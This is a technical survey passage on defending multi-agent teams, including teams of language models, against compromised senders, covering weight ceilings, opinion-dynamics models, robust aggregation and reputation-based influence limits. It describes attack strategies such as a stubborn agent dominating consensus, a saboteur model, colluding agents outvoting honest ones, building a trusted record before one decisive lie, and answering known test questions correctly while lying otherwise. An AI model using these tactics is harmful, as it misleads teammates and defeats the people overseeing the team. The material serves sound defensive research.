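| Rounds | $u = 0.1$ | $u = 0.2$ | $u = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

If the honest agents start with different values but weight one another equally, their average follows the same formula. Attention recomputes the weights every round, so a sender may not always reach the ceiling. The table shows the worst case, in which it does. Two colluding senders at $u = 0.2$ each have the same effect as one at $u = 0.4$, with a combined share of 0.92 after five rounds.

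With a ceiling of 0.3 in each round, even adding a second round of messages, which improved TarMAC's results at road junctions, could raise one sender's share from 0.3 to 0.51. Keeping the share at 0.3 after ten rounds would require a ceiling of 0.035 in each round. With eight senders, that would leave at least 72% of each round's weight for the null option.

This process is an example of a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and other agents' opinions, using fixed weights. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017), DeGroot proposed the model as a way for experts to agree on probabilities. The psychologist John French had earlier used a special case to study social power, meaning the weight of one person's initial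 opinion in the group's final one.

In an example from the tutorial, three agents stand in a row, and each averages its own opinion equally with those of its neighbours. The final opinion gives the middle agent a share of 3/7 and the other two 2/7 each. In general, if $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, the long-run shares $p_j$ satisfy

$$p_j = \sum_i p_i\, w_{ij}$$

An agent therefore has a large share if influential agents listen to it, as *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains. If a ceiling keeps every $w_{ij}$ at or below $u$, including the weight that agent $j$ gives itself, the right-hand side of the equation is also at most $u$, because the shares $p_i$ sum to one. No agent can then hold more than $u$ of the consensus after any number of rounds.

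A compromised sender escapes this limit by giving its own opinion a weight of 1, so that its opinion never changes. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if exactly one agent does this, and it influences everyone else directly or through others, the whole group eventually adopts its opinion.

Partial stubbornness also has a large effect. If an agent gives itself a weight of $q$ and every other agent gives it a weight of $u$, its long-run share of influence is $u/(1-q+u)$. At $u = 0.2$ and $q = 0.9$, this is 0.67. An honest agent that updates slowly can therefore dominate a team.

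### Returning to one's own observation

Agents can stop this drift by giving a fixed weight $r$ to their own original observation $x_0$ in every round:

$$x_{t+1} = uc + r x_0 + (1-u-r)x_t$$

When the values stop changing, $x_{t+1} = x_t$, which gives

$$x = \frac{uc + r x_0}{u+r}$$

The compromised sender's share settles at $u/(u+r)$. For $u = 0.2$ and $r = 0.3$, this limit is 0.4, and the share reaches 0.39 after five rounds.

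An agent has to give the extra weight to its original observation. Giving extra weight to its current opinion only delays the drift, because the attacker's earlier messages have already influenced that opinion.

The long-run share falls to $u$ only if $r = 1-u$, which leaves no weight for honest teammates. Alternatively, agents can forward only their original observations. Each sender's influence then stays within its ceiling however many rounds the team runs, but agents can no longer build on one another's conclusions.

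The Friedkin–Johnsen model, a 1990s extension of DeGroot's, describes agents that keep returning to their starting opinions. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) use it in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* to analyse attacks on teams of language models. For a large team in which everyone talks to everyone, their result is the formula $u/(u+r)$ in different notation.

They also analyse a star, in which a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, called leaves, and the leaves never talk directly to one another. With $r = 0.3$ and a total weight of 0.2 on the compromised sender wherever agents have a choice of senders, their formulas give these long-run shares for a large team:

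| Position of the compromised sender | Long-run share |
|---|---|
| Leaf of a star | 0.22 |
| Fully connected team | 0.40 |
| Centre of a star | 0.70 |

A compromised leaf has less influence because its message must pass through the centre, which mixes in its own observation. The centre is each leaf's only sender, so if it is compromised, a ceiling on its weight has no effect unless the leaves have a null option or give more weight to themselves.

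Adding honest agents doesn't reduce the compromised sender's long-run share in the honest agents' values if its weight can still reach a fixed ceiling. In a fully connected team of 101 agents with $r = 0.3$, that share would be about 0.02 if all teammates got equal weights, but it is 0.4 if the compromised sender always gets a weight of 0.2. A larger team therefore gives more protection only if the ceiling falls as the team grows.

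It is uncertain how well these formulas describe language models. Abedini and colleagues report a close match across several models and tasks, and that opinions usually settle within ten rounds. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) found a much poorer fit when three agents in a ring discussed medical diagnoses for five rounds. DeGroot's model explained 12% to 30% of the variation in how opinions changed, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model explained 30% to 37%.

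In 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one agent's probability for the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above every agent's starting value, which averaging cannot produce. Pokharel and Dantu therefore propose that each agent is drawn towards a hidden belief that may differ from its first answer. The average pull was 0.34 to 0.36 per round across the three models they tested, close to the $r$ of 0.3 used here. But the estimates for individual agents were very imprecise, and including the hidden belief clearly improved predictions of new runs only for Llama.

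Drift can also occur without an attacker. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) ran groups of LLM agents whose opinions should have settled at 0.50 under DeGroot averaging. Small distortions in how the models expressed and read opinions accumulated over 20 rounds. Two OpenAI models ended at 0.44 and 0.50, but a Claude model ended at 0.15 and a Llama model at 0.01. The drift was small when agents also returned to their initial opinions.

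### A central agent with four leaves

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, propose a cap for a star in which one compromised leaf inflates its weight at the centre. They put the weights that agents give one another into a matrix $P$ and add up the influence over all future rounds:

$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2P^2 + \dots$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma = 0.9$, so each round counts 10% less than the one before. Their measure of fragility is the condition number of $M$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector. When it is high, some small disturbances can have a disproportionately large effect.

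With four leaves each weighted 0.25, the condition number is about 28.6. For the case where one leaf takes all of the centre's weight, Parks and Alharthi give an upper bound of 98.5, which they describe as 3.4 times the value without an attack.

That comparison overstates the damage because 28.6 is an exact value and 98.5 is a loose bound. The same bound is 86 at equal weights. When a leaf has all the weight, the exact condition number is about 35, less than a quarter higher than 28.6.

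The condition number is also a poor measure of how much one leaf controls the centre. In the same model, the leaf's effect on the centre is proportional to its weight, so raising the weight from 0.25 to 1 quadruples the effect.

Their remedy caps each leaf's weight at $W/\ell$, where $W$ is the total weight that the centre gives its leaves and $\ell$ is the number of leaves. This restores the condition number to 28.6, but only because it makes all the leaf weights equal, as a ceiling of $1/n$ does among $n$ senders. The centre can then no longer give a decisive leaf more weight than an uninformed one.

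The experiments did not test the bound or the cap. Parks and Alharthi had copies of Qwen2.5-7B update a small record over 12 steps, arranged as a chain, a star or a fully connected group, with 100 trials for each. Adding 15 to a number in the record changed its final value by an average of 238 in the chain, 247 in the group and 444 in the star. The condition numbers increase in the same order (10, 13 and 28.6), but three arrangements are too few to establish a pattern. No leaf in the star was malicious. The centre was a language model that read four proposals and wrote its own answer, so it had no explicit weights to cap.

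## When one teammate alone has the answer

In Parks and Alharthi's star network, equal weights prevent the central agent from favouring a leaf agent that alone knows the answer. Looser ceilings have the same drawback, but less severely. The ceiling causes some of the loss, and the rest would occur under any rule because a lone honest expert and a lone liar can send exactly the same message.

### Two cases with the same messages

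In the team of eight, seven teammates report nothing and the eighth reports a target in the east. Either the eighth sender is honest and the target is there, or the sender is compromised and the target is in the west, unseen by anyone. The receiver gets identical messages in both cases, so if it decides from those messages alone, it must turn east with the same probability $q$ in each. It is right with probability $q$ if the sender is honest and $1-q$ if the sender is lying, so its worst-case chance of being right is at most 1/2.

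Hard ceilings, sparse normalizations and temperature are all rules of this kind. They can raise or lower $q$, but they can't make it high for the honest sender and low for the liar.

The argument rests on four premises, and a designer has to make one of them false to avoid its conclusion. The first is that a compromised sender can send anything an honest one could. This holds for learned vectors, but it would fail if each report had to include something the attacker couldn't forge, such as an image signed by a tamper-proof camera. The second is that nobody else, including the receiver, has evidence about the target, so the sender's message is decisive. The third is that the receiver has no information outside the messages, such as a track record, that distinguishes honest senders from compromised ones. The fourth is that the receiver has to act before it can check the report. This fails for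 a drone that can fly a short way east and look again, since a false report would delay it only a little.

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove a version in which adversaries contradict an honest expert. There are $m$ possible answers, one expert who knows the right one, and any number of honest teammates who know nothing. If $m-1$ adversaries each name a different wrong answer, the receiver sees every answer named once, whichever is right. The receiver's best worst-case forecast then gives each answer probability $1/m$, as if it had read no messages. With two possible answers, one adversary is enough to cause this, regardless of the number of uninformed teammates.

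In the earlier example with a ceiling of 0.3, an honest report of 1 and a false report of −1 cancelled out. If the receiver has no reason to trust one sender more than the other, no rule does better in the worst case than choosing between them with a coin flip. With four possible directions, one liar can add only one false candidate, so the receiver can narrow the choice from four to two.

Guo and Kong also relate the damage to how much the team depends on a few reports. They measure a rule by its regret, which is its expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who reads only the honest reports and knows how they relate to the truth. Let $S$ be the most that changing $k$ reports could move the ideal forecaster's probability, across all the situations the receiver considers possible. With two possible answers, $k$ adversaries and squared error as the loss, the best achievable worst-case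 regret lies between

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}S^2 \quad\text{and}\quad S^2$$

where $\alpha$ is a lower limit on the probability of any combination of reports that can occur. If no single report can move the probability by more than 0.1, one adversary can cause a regret of at most 0.01. A decisive sender can move it from 0 to 1, so the upper limit gives no protection. As Guo and Kong explain, an adversary can imitate an important expert and take the opposite view.

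### Signal and noise under a ceiling

When all senders are honest, how much a ceiling hurts performance depends on what the uninformed teammates send. If they send zero vectors, a decisive sender with a weight of 0.3 produces an aggregate of exactly 0.3, and a policy that turns east whenever the aggregate exceeds 0.15 is right every time. In this case the ceiling only shrinks the aggregate. Training can compensate by raising the policy's gain, but that also restores a liar's influence.

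Learned messages are rarely so quiet. A teammate that has seen no target still encodes its position, its surroundings and its memory, and some of that may leak into the part of the aggregate that the policy reads as a direction. As a simple model, let each of the seven uninformed teammates send independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The decisive sender has weight $u$ and reports 1 or −1. The others share the remaining weight equally, so each has $(1-u)/7$. The standard deviations of independent noises combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total noise is $(1-u)/\sqrt{7}$ and the ratio of signal to noise is

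$$\frac{u\sqrt{7}}{1-u}$$

| Decisive sender's weight | Noise in the aggregate | Signal over noise | Chance that the aggregate points the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (equal weights) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.13 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 2.65 | 99.6% |
| 0.886 (no ceiling, lead of 4) | 0.04 | 20.6 | almost 100% |

Increasing the gain can't make up for this loss, because a steeper policy amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Solving the formula for $u$ shows that the ceiling must be at least 0.38 for the receiver to get the direction right 95% of the time, and at least 0.47 for 99%.

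The same numbers apply when no teammate has found anything and a compromised sender lies. Under a ceiling of 0.3, a false report of east makes the aggregate positive 87% of the time.

In a larger team, independent noise averages out, so a fixed ceiling does less harm. With 100 senders and a weight of 0.3, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 1.13 to 4.3. But neighbouring agents often make the same errors. If all the uninformed teammates send identical noise, the ratio is $u/(1-u)$ whatever the team's size. At a weight of 0.3 it is 0.43, and the aggregate points the right way 67% of the time.

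A null option with zero content helps because it can take weight that would otherwise go to noise. If the decisive sender has a weight of 0.3, the null option 0.5 and the seven other teammates 0.2 between them, the signal-to-noise ratio is 4.0 and the aggregate is almost always right. Under constrained softmax, the null option's score must be about 2.9 higher than those of the uninformed teammates to produce these weights. If one teammate is lying, the null option can make that teammate's false report just as easy to read.

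### How much weight an expert deserves

Neither calculation shows what the ceiling should be, because both leave out how likely a sender is to be compromised. If the receiver can estimate that probability, a classical result about voting gives the best weights.

Suppose east and west are equally likely and a sender names the right one with probability $p$. It says "east" with probability $p$ when the target is in the east and $1-p$ when it is in the west. Hearing "east" therefore multiplies the odds in favour of east by $p/(1-p)$. If the senders' errors are independent, the receiver can multiply these factors together, which is the same as adding their logarithms. The best weight for a vote is therefore the log-odds of its being right:

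$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). A sender only as accurate as a coin flip gets a weight of 0, and a sender who is never wrong gets an infinite weight. The infinite weight is one reason training with only honest senders can lead to extreme attention weights.

A perfect expert's weight is finite if the expert might be compromised. Suppose each sender is independently compromised with probability 0.05, and a compromised sender always names the wrong direction. The expert is then right 95% of the time, so its log-odds are $\ln 19 = 2.94$. A teammate who is right 60% of the time when not compromised is right 57% of the time overall, so its log-odds are 0.28. In a team with one expert and seven such teammates, the expert's share of the total weight is $2.94/(2.94 + 7 \times 0.28)$,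 or about 0.60. Softmax produces this share when the expert's score is 2.3 above each teammate's.

An expert with more than half of the weight always decides the vote, so the receiver is right 95% of the time. If the expert's weight is capped at 0.3 and the other seven teammates have 0.1 each, they sometimes outvote the expert, and the receiver is right 89% of the time. With equal weights, it is right 75% of the time.

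The result changes with the probability of compromise, but not steadily in one direction:

| Chance that a sender is compromised | Expert's log-odds | Log-odds of a 60% teammate | Expert's share among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 0.15 | 1.73 | 0.04 | 0.86 |

As suspicion of every teammate grows, the expert's share of the teammates' votes falls at first, then rises because strong suspicion leaves the weaker teammates' votes almost worthless. Distrust of everyone is therefore a reason to give the expert less weight relative to evidence that no attacker can tamper with, such as the receiver's own sensors, but not a reason to set a low ceiling on the expert's share of the votes. If those sensors are right 90% of the time, their log-odds are 2.20. A perfect expert with no support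 from other teammates should override them when the chance of compromise is 0.05 but not when it is 0.15, and the expert and the sensors deserve equal weight at 0.10.

A low ceiling makes more sense against an attacker who knows which teammate is the expert. If eight senders are each compromised with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one is compromised is 0.34. If instead an attack occurs with probability 0.34 and always hits the expert, the expert's log-odds drop to 0.68, the other seven rise to 0.41 each, and the expert's share should be only 0.19. A share of 0.3 would be right if the chance of an attack on the expert were about 0.23.

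The expert's weight also depends on how often it has the answer. The weight of 2.94 assumes that an honest expert always knows where the target is. If it knows only a fraction $r$ of the time and otherwise reports nothing, while a compromised sender always makes a false report, then hearing a report multiplies the odds by $19r$ instead of 19. The weight should be 2.25 if the expert knows half of the time and 0.64 if it knows a tenth of the time. Once $r$ falls below 1/19, a report is more likely to be false than true. A receiver therefore has the least reason to believe reports of rare sightings, even though a team most needs a decisive sender for those.

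The assumption of independent errors also matters. In an example from Strnad, 3,000 voters are each right 52.5% of the time and one is right 73.1% of the time. If the 3,000 make independent errors, their collective decision is right 99.7% of the time. If they all copy one source, they should together get no more weight than one of them would alone. A rule that still counts them separately lets them outvote the better voter, and its accuracy falls to 52.5%. Eleven copies would be enough to outvote the better voter. In the team of eight with a 0.05 chance of compromise, seven teammates who share one source should together get little more than a single vote, and the expert's share should be close to 0.9.

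### When everyone is equally informed

A receiver that doesn't know how its teammates' errors are related, or how attackers will behave, can look for the rule with the lowest worst-case regret. Guo and Kong solved this problem for senders who are all equally accurate. Each honest sender reports "high" or "low" as evidence about a yes-or-no question. The adversaries know the truth and everyone's reports, and can work together.

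When the loss is the absolute error of the forecast and the share of adversaries is small enough, the best rule is a truncated mean. If there are $k$ adversaries among $n$ senders, the receiver discards the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest reports and averages the rest. When $x$ senders report "high", the forecast is

$$\frac{x-k}{n-2k}$$

or 0 if $x$ is at most $k$, and 1 if $x$ is at least $n-k$.

This defence has little downside when senders are interchangeable. If both answers are equally likely and each honest sender is right 80% of the time, one adversary among eight raises the worst-case regret from 0.20 to 0.23. The regret depends on the fraction of adversaries, not the size of the team.

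However, a lone dissenter has no effect on the truncated mean. With eight senders and one adversary, the forecast is 0 whether one sender reports "high" or none does. The best rule under squared error is less extreme, but it gives 0.23 in both cases. The rule is optimal because no honest sender in this model knows more than the others. The model doesn't cover teams with a decisive sender, where Guo and Kong's negative results apply instead.

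Even without adversaries, following the best-informed sender can be a mistake if the others know something too. Researchers have studied this problem in liquid democracy, where people can vote themselves or pass their vote to someone else, who can pass it on again, so a few voters may end up with very large weights. The German Pirate Party used such a system from 2010. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) reports that one member received so many votes that *Der Spiegel* likened that member's vote to a decree.

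Deferring to one teammate does the most harm in large groups. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all defer to someone who is right 70% of the time, the group is right only 70% of the time. Log-odds weighting would give that person about twice the weight of an ordinary voter. In a group of seven, the majority is right 71% of the time, so deferring to the better voter lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point. But when one teammate alone has the answer, the others are only guessing, and adding more of them doesn't help.

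Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, proved that the problem persists even if voters delegate only to better-informed people. No method in which voters consider only their own neighbours in the network is guaranteed to do at least as well as direct voting in every case and better in some. They also found a method that is, but it needs information from beyond each voter's neighbourhood.

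*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) argues that this result depends on networks that funnel votes to a few people. In the paper's models, any voter can delegate to any other, partly at random. The paper proves that delegation does no harm in large groups if the largest weight grows more slowly than the number of voters and delegation raises average competence by at least a fixed amount. A weight ceiling that falls as the team grows satisfies the condition on weight. The paper also reports that Kahng and colleagues had proved a positive result for a much stricter cap, where the number of votes one person can receive grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$ for $n$ voters. For a million voters, this square root is less than 4.

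Gölz and colleagues doubt that caps work among people, because voters can get around a cap by copying the delegate's ballot. Agents could do the same if one repeated a teammate's report as its own. Gölz and colleagues propose letting each voter name two acceptable delegates and having a central system choose between them to keep the largest weight low.

A sender's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much weight it should get. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies voters who delegate before some public event, such as a misleading news report, that makes some people more reliable and others less. Suppose each voter in a large crowd is right 60% of the time, with or without a misleading report, so the majority is almost always right. The voters then delegate to many people who are each right 90% of the time in normal conditions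 and 40% of the time after a misleading report. If the two conditions are equally likely, average accuracy rises to 65%, but the majority is now almost always wrong after a misleading report, so the group's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 50%.

A receiver rewarded for average performance during training could make the same mistake, for example by giving most of its attention to drones whose cameras all fail in fog. The safest rule of Gilbert and colleagues delegates only to voters who are better in every condition, so few voters may qualify when the ranking changes with the conditions.

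### Defences that assume overlapping knowledge

Sun and colleagues defend against bad messages by taking a majority vote over small subsets of the messages. The method's formal guarantee shows how a defence can work as intended and still lose a decisive report. They justify the method by observing that honest messages usually contain overlapping information and suggest similar decisions.

Eight messages form 56 subsets of three. Any one sender appears in 21 of them and is absent from 35. If the winning action has more than 21 votes, at least one of those votes must come from a subset without the attacker. This guarantees only that some set of honest messages would have led to the chosen action.

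Suppose only one honest sender has seen the target, which is in the east, and the policy goes west whenever it lacks that sender's message. West wins by 35 votes to 21, and the guarantee certifies this result because the 35 subsets that chose west contain only honest messages. Larger subsets would include that sender more often. But for continuous actions, where the receiver takes the median choice, the guarantee requires that more than half of the subsets exclude the attacker. If the design allows for one attacker, any single honest sender is therefore also in fewer than half of the subsets.

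A false report can also win without violating the guarantee. If the uninformed subsets spread their 35 votes over several directions and a few happen to choose east, a false report of a target there can win with those votes plus its own 21. The guarantee still holds because some honest messages did lead to that action.

Sun and colleagues tested teams of nine or ten agents with subsets of two. In one task, distributors shared samples of the demand from 300 buyers, so every message was evidence about the same quantity. In the other, agents with short-range sensors searched for food and told one another what they saw. With one or two attackers, the defended agent's reward stayed close to its reward without an attack. Larger subsets increased the reward without an attack but gave less protection against one, which Sun and colleagues describe as a trade-off between sharing information and robustness.

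Training can also encourage teammates to share knowledge more widely, so that the team depends less on any one message. Ma and colleagues do this with DMAC, which retrains teams whose communication relies on a few channels. A second network learns to block the channels the team needs most, while blocking as few as possible. The team then trains with those channels blocked and has to find other ways to coordinate.

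The table shows the percentage of tasks that teams using T2MAC completed before and after retraining. In the attack, an adversary learned to send the most harmful messages it could find.

| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II battle | 81.2 → 83.7 | 27.8 → 60.4 |
| Navigation to landmarks | 87.4 → 89.5 | 30.1 → 62.7 |
| Road junctions | 91.7 → 93.8 | 45.8 → 70.4 |
| Catching prey | 88.6 → 90.7 | 37.9 → 66.3 |

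Sun and colleagues' method reached only 38% to 51% under the same attack. In StarCraft II, retraining almost doubled the use of the least-used channel and reduced the use of the most-used one by about 10%, while total communication barely changed.

The teams also improved slightly without an attack, so in these tasks their original dependence on a few channels was unnecessary. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the original training had settled on a mediocre solution. The result is good evidence that limiting concentration during training can leave performance intact when several teammates have useful information, but it doesn't extend to teams where one agent alone has the answer. If only one agent can see the target, blocking its channel cuts off that information, and at best training can find a route through a third agent.

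### A team with one scout

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) tested a team that depends on one sender in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*. On one StarCraft II map, an Overseer and two Roaches fight four enemy Reapers. Both sides start at random points, and only the Overseer knows where the enemy is. The Roaches can't fight effectively unless they receive its message. A second map adds another Roach.

The researchers picked an agent at random and trained it to send harmful messages while otherwise behaving normally. The team's win rate on the smaller map fell sharply. They then added a filter in which one network detects suspicious messages and another tries to reconstruct the original messages, and the win rate recovered to around 55%.

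This recovery seems to contradict the argument that no rule can tell an honest expert from a liar. It was probably possible because the attacker could only add a disturbance to the message it would honestly have sent, and its training penalized large changes. A false message from the Overseer could therefore still contain traces of the enemy's true position, and the second network could learn to recover them. Xue and colleagues also chose the attacker at random and did not report separate results for games in which it was the Overseer, so the recovery may partly reflect games in which a Roach was compromised and the Overseer's report was still available.

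When the attacker trained against a fixed filter, the win rate on the scout map fell again. Training the filter against a population of attackers raised the team's average return from 16.3 to 17.7.

The same study attacked TarMAC on road junctions, where each car sees its own surroundings and no car is the others' only source of information. One compromised car reduced the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2% on a small map with up to five cars, and from 94.9% to 88.8% on a larger one with up to 20. The second figure is uncertain by about seven points. No experiment in the study capped the attention weights.

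### Experts among language models

Teams of language models often behave as if there were a low limit on the weight of each member's messages, even when nobody has set one. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four models, only one of which had the expert information, discussed a problem for four rounds and then took a majority vote. In two of the tasks, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. In a third, they ranked candidates for student president.

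The table shows how much larger the team's error was than that of the expert working alone.

| Task | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is |
|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 79% | 82% |
| Survival at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Student president | 99% | 74% |

Identifying the expert helped in only one of the three tasks, even with instructions optimized to make the other members defer. Human teams in earlier studies usually matched their expert once they knew who it was. In the transcripts, the models tended to propose compromises between the expert's ranking and their own. Teams that compromised more did worse on the Moon and student tasks, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. The gap widened as the team grew from two to eight members.

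These three tasks used small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on five sets of exam-style questions. The teams' accuracy was 6% to 41% below what they would have reached by always following a member with the right answer. This standard is demanding because the best-informed member changed from question to question. On the hardest set, a team told which member was best on each question answered 36% correctly, while the best single model answered 29% correctly.

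The reluctance to follow one member also offered some protection against sabotage. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results on the two survival tasks barely changed. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the same habit of compromise weakens the influence of experts and saboteurs alike. But none of the saboteur's teammates had expert information, so the results don't show how often a team would follow an expert when a saboteur claims the same authority.

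## Ceilings that change with a sender's record

A receiver can't tell an honest expert from a liar when both send the same message, but it may have a record of how each has behaved. If one has made twenty accurate reports and the other joined the team a minute ago, the receiver has a reason to give them different ceilings.

Constrained softmax already accepts a separate ceiling $u_j$ for each sender, which limits how far that sender can move the aggregate to $2u_jV$. In the earlier case, an honest report of 1 and a false report of −1 cancelled under a common ceiling of 0.3. If the honest sender instead has a ceiling of 0.6 because of its good record, and every other sender has a ceiling of 0.1, the honest report gets a weight of 0.6, the false one gets 0.1, and the aggregate is 0.5. If the compromised sender has the good record, the aggregate is −0.5. The protection therefore depends on the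 rule used to set ceilings from senders' records.

### The Influence Limiter

The Influence Limiter, a rule with proven guarantees, comes from recommender systems, which use people's ratings to predict what a particular user will like. It defends against sellers who create fake accounts to promote their products. Resnick and Sami introduced it in 2007 and describe it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008).

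Ratings of an item arrive one at a time, and each changes the system's prediction for the target user. When the target later rates the item, the system calculates how much each earlier rating reduced or increased the prediction error. It then limits the harm each rater can do on the next item to that rater's net benefit on all past items plus a small constant, $c/n$.

Here $n$ is the number of false identities the system must withstand, and $c$ is the total damage the designer will tolerate. Resnick and Sami call a recommender $(n, c)$-robust if no attacker with at most $n$ identities can cause more than $c$ immediate damage, summed over all items. The rule achieves this, under mild technical assumptions, because any harm uses up the rater's allowance. Each identity can do at most $c/n$ net harm, so $n$ identities together can do at most $c$.

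For example, suppose a rating is 1 for "like" and 0 for "dislike", and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the target's own rating. A rater's allowance $b$ is its past net benefit plus $c/n$. The system moves the prediction a fraction $\min(1, b)$ of the way towards the rater's rating. This keeps the harm within the allowance. Moving the prediction all the way could raise the error by at most 1, and squared error is convex, so moving it a fraction of the way raises the error by at most that fraction.

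In an example with $n = 10$ and $c = 1$, a new rater's allowance is 0.1, and every prediction starts at 0.5. One rater gives six items a rating of 1. The target likes the first four and dislikes the last two.

| Item | Allowance before | Prediction after the rating | Change in error | Allowance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0.100 | 0.550 | −0.048 | 0.148 |
| 2 (right) | 0.148 | 0.574 | −0.068 | 0.216 |
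| 3 (right) | 0.216 | 0.608 | −0.096 | 0.312 |
| 4 (right) | 0.312 | 0.656 | −0.132 | 0.444 |
| 5 (wrong) | 0.444 | 0.722 | +0.271 | 0.173 |
| 6 (wrong) | 0.173 | 0.586 | +0.094 | 0.079 |

The four good ratings reduced the error by 0.344 and the two bad ones increased it by 0.365, so the rater's net harm is 0.021. If the rater keeps giving bad ratings, its allowance shrinks towards zero and its net harm never reaches 0.1.

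Resnick and Sami contrast this with voting rules that put a fixed limit on each participant's effect. A fixed limit prevents damage on every item, whereas their method limits the total damage, so an informative rater can gain influence over time. Their method also gives raters who want influence a reason to be honest, since accurate ratings are the only way to earn it.

### The price of robustness

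The limits also restrain honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the Influence Limiter discards at most on the order of $\log(n/c)$ units of information from an honest rater. The total extra error from limiting that rater, across all the items it ever rates, has the same bound.

The logarithm appears because a rater's allowance grows by multiplication. In the example, each correct rating multiplies the allowance by about 1.5 while it is small. A rater who is always right reaches full influence after 7 ratings when $c/n$ is 0.1, after 13 when it is 0.01 and after 19 when it is 0.001. Preparing for ten times as many false identities therefore keeps each honest rater at reduced influence for only about six more ratings.

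Their second result is that no method can do fundamentally better. In the worst case, any $(n, c)$-robust recommender must discard information on the order of $\log(n/c)$ from every genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. A simplified version goes as follows:

1. If $n$ attackers guess whether the target will like each item, about $n/2^k$ of them will have been right every time after $k$ items.
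2. The system can't distinguish these lucky guessers from an expert with the same record.
3. Suppose it gives everyone with that record full influence, each on a different item. A random guess raises the expected error there from 0.25 to 0.5, so the expected damage is about $0.25\,n/2^k$.
4. Keeping this damage below $c$ requires $k$ to be at least $\log_2(n/4c)$.

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$, even a perfect expert must wait at least 8 items for full influence, and the rule in the example makes it wait 19. Resnick and Sami acknowledge a constant-factor gap like this one between their two bounds.

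If an attacker can create any number of identities, $n$ and $\log(n/c)$ have no limit, so a recommender that is robust against such an attacker must discard all the information from genuine raters. A team with a fixed roster of eight avoids this problem because $n$ can't exceed 8.

### From raters to teammates

A receiver can turn an allowance into a ceiling if it knows how sensitive its results are. Suppose the loss from a decision changes at most $K$ times as fast as the aggregate. A sender with ceiling $u_j$ can then add at most $2u_jVK$ to the loss, so the receiver should set

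$$u_j = \frac{b_j}{2VK}$$

where $b_j$ is the sender's allowance. With $V = 1$ and $K = 0.5$, the ceiling simply equals the allowance, up to a maximum of 1. This works for continuous actions such as acceleration. With a choice between east and west, a tiny shift in the aggregate can flip the action and cause the whole loss at once, unless the receiver chooses at random with probabilities that change smoothly.

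Assigning credit is also harder in a team, because messages arrive together and a removal test may give no credit to two teammates who report the same target. The receiver could process the messages in a fixed order, as the recommender does, but then the first sender gets the credit for what both knew. A compromised sender could build a record by reporting first what everyone can see.

A greater obstacle is that the receiver has to learn who was right. A recommender learns this when the target user rates the item. A drone that ignores a report of a target in the east may never find out whether the target was there, and an honest newcomer with a low ceiling then has no way to earn a higher one. According to *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), when teams of language models debate a question, usually only the combined answer is visible, so nobody observes what each agent contributed.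 Abedini and colleagues solve this by periodically giving their agents questions with known answers and setting the weights from the results. This requires a central operator, and an attacker who recognizes the test questions can answer those correctly and lie on the rest.

### Saving up for one lie

A sender may also behave well until an important decision comes up. In the example, a rater gains full influence after seven correct ratings and can then raise the error on the next item by 0.75. If the first seven items were trivial and the eighth is critical, the limit on total error has protected very little. The receiver can count each decision in proportion to its stakes, so that a sender needs 100 times the allowance to have the same influence on a decision 100 times as important. However, this raises the requirement for honest experts as well.

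An attacker who breaks into a trusted teammate inherits its record. The Influence Limiter still keeps that sender's net harm over its lifetime below $c/n$, but the attacker can use all of the accumulated allowance to do damage after the break-in. Capping the allowance at 0.3, for example, would limit the later damage to 0.3, but it would also limit the best senders.

The MiniRep system addresses delayed attacks by evaluating each agent's current answer as well as its past. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and a second network checks for signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model. Relying on the past alone is risky because, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate, three malicious agents can outvote seven honest ones if their average weight is more than 7/3 that of the honest agents.

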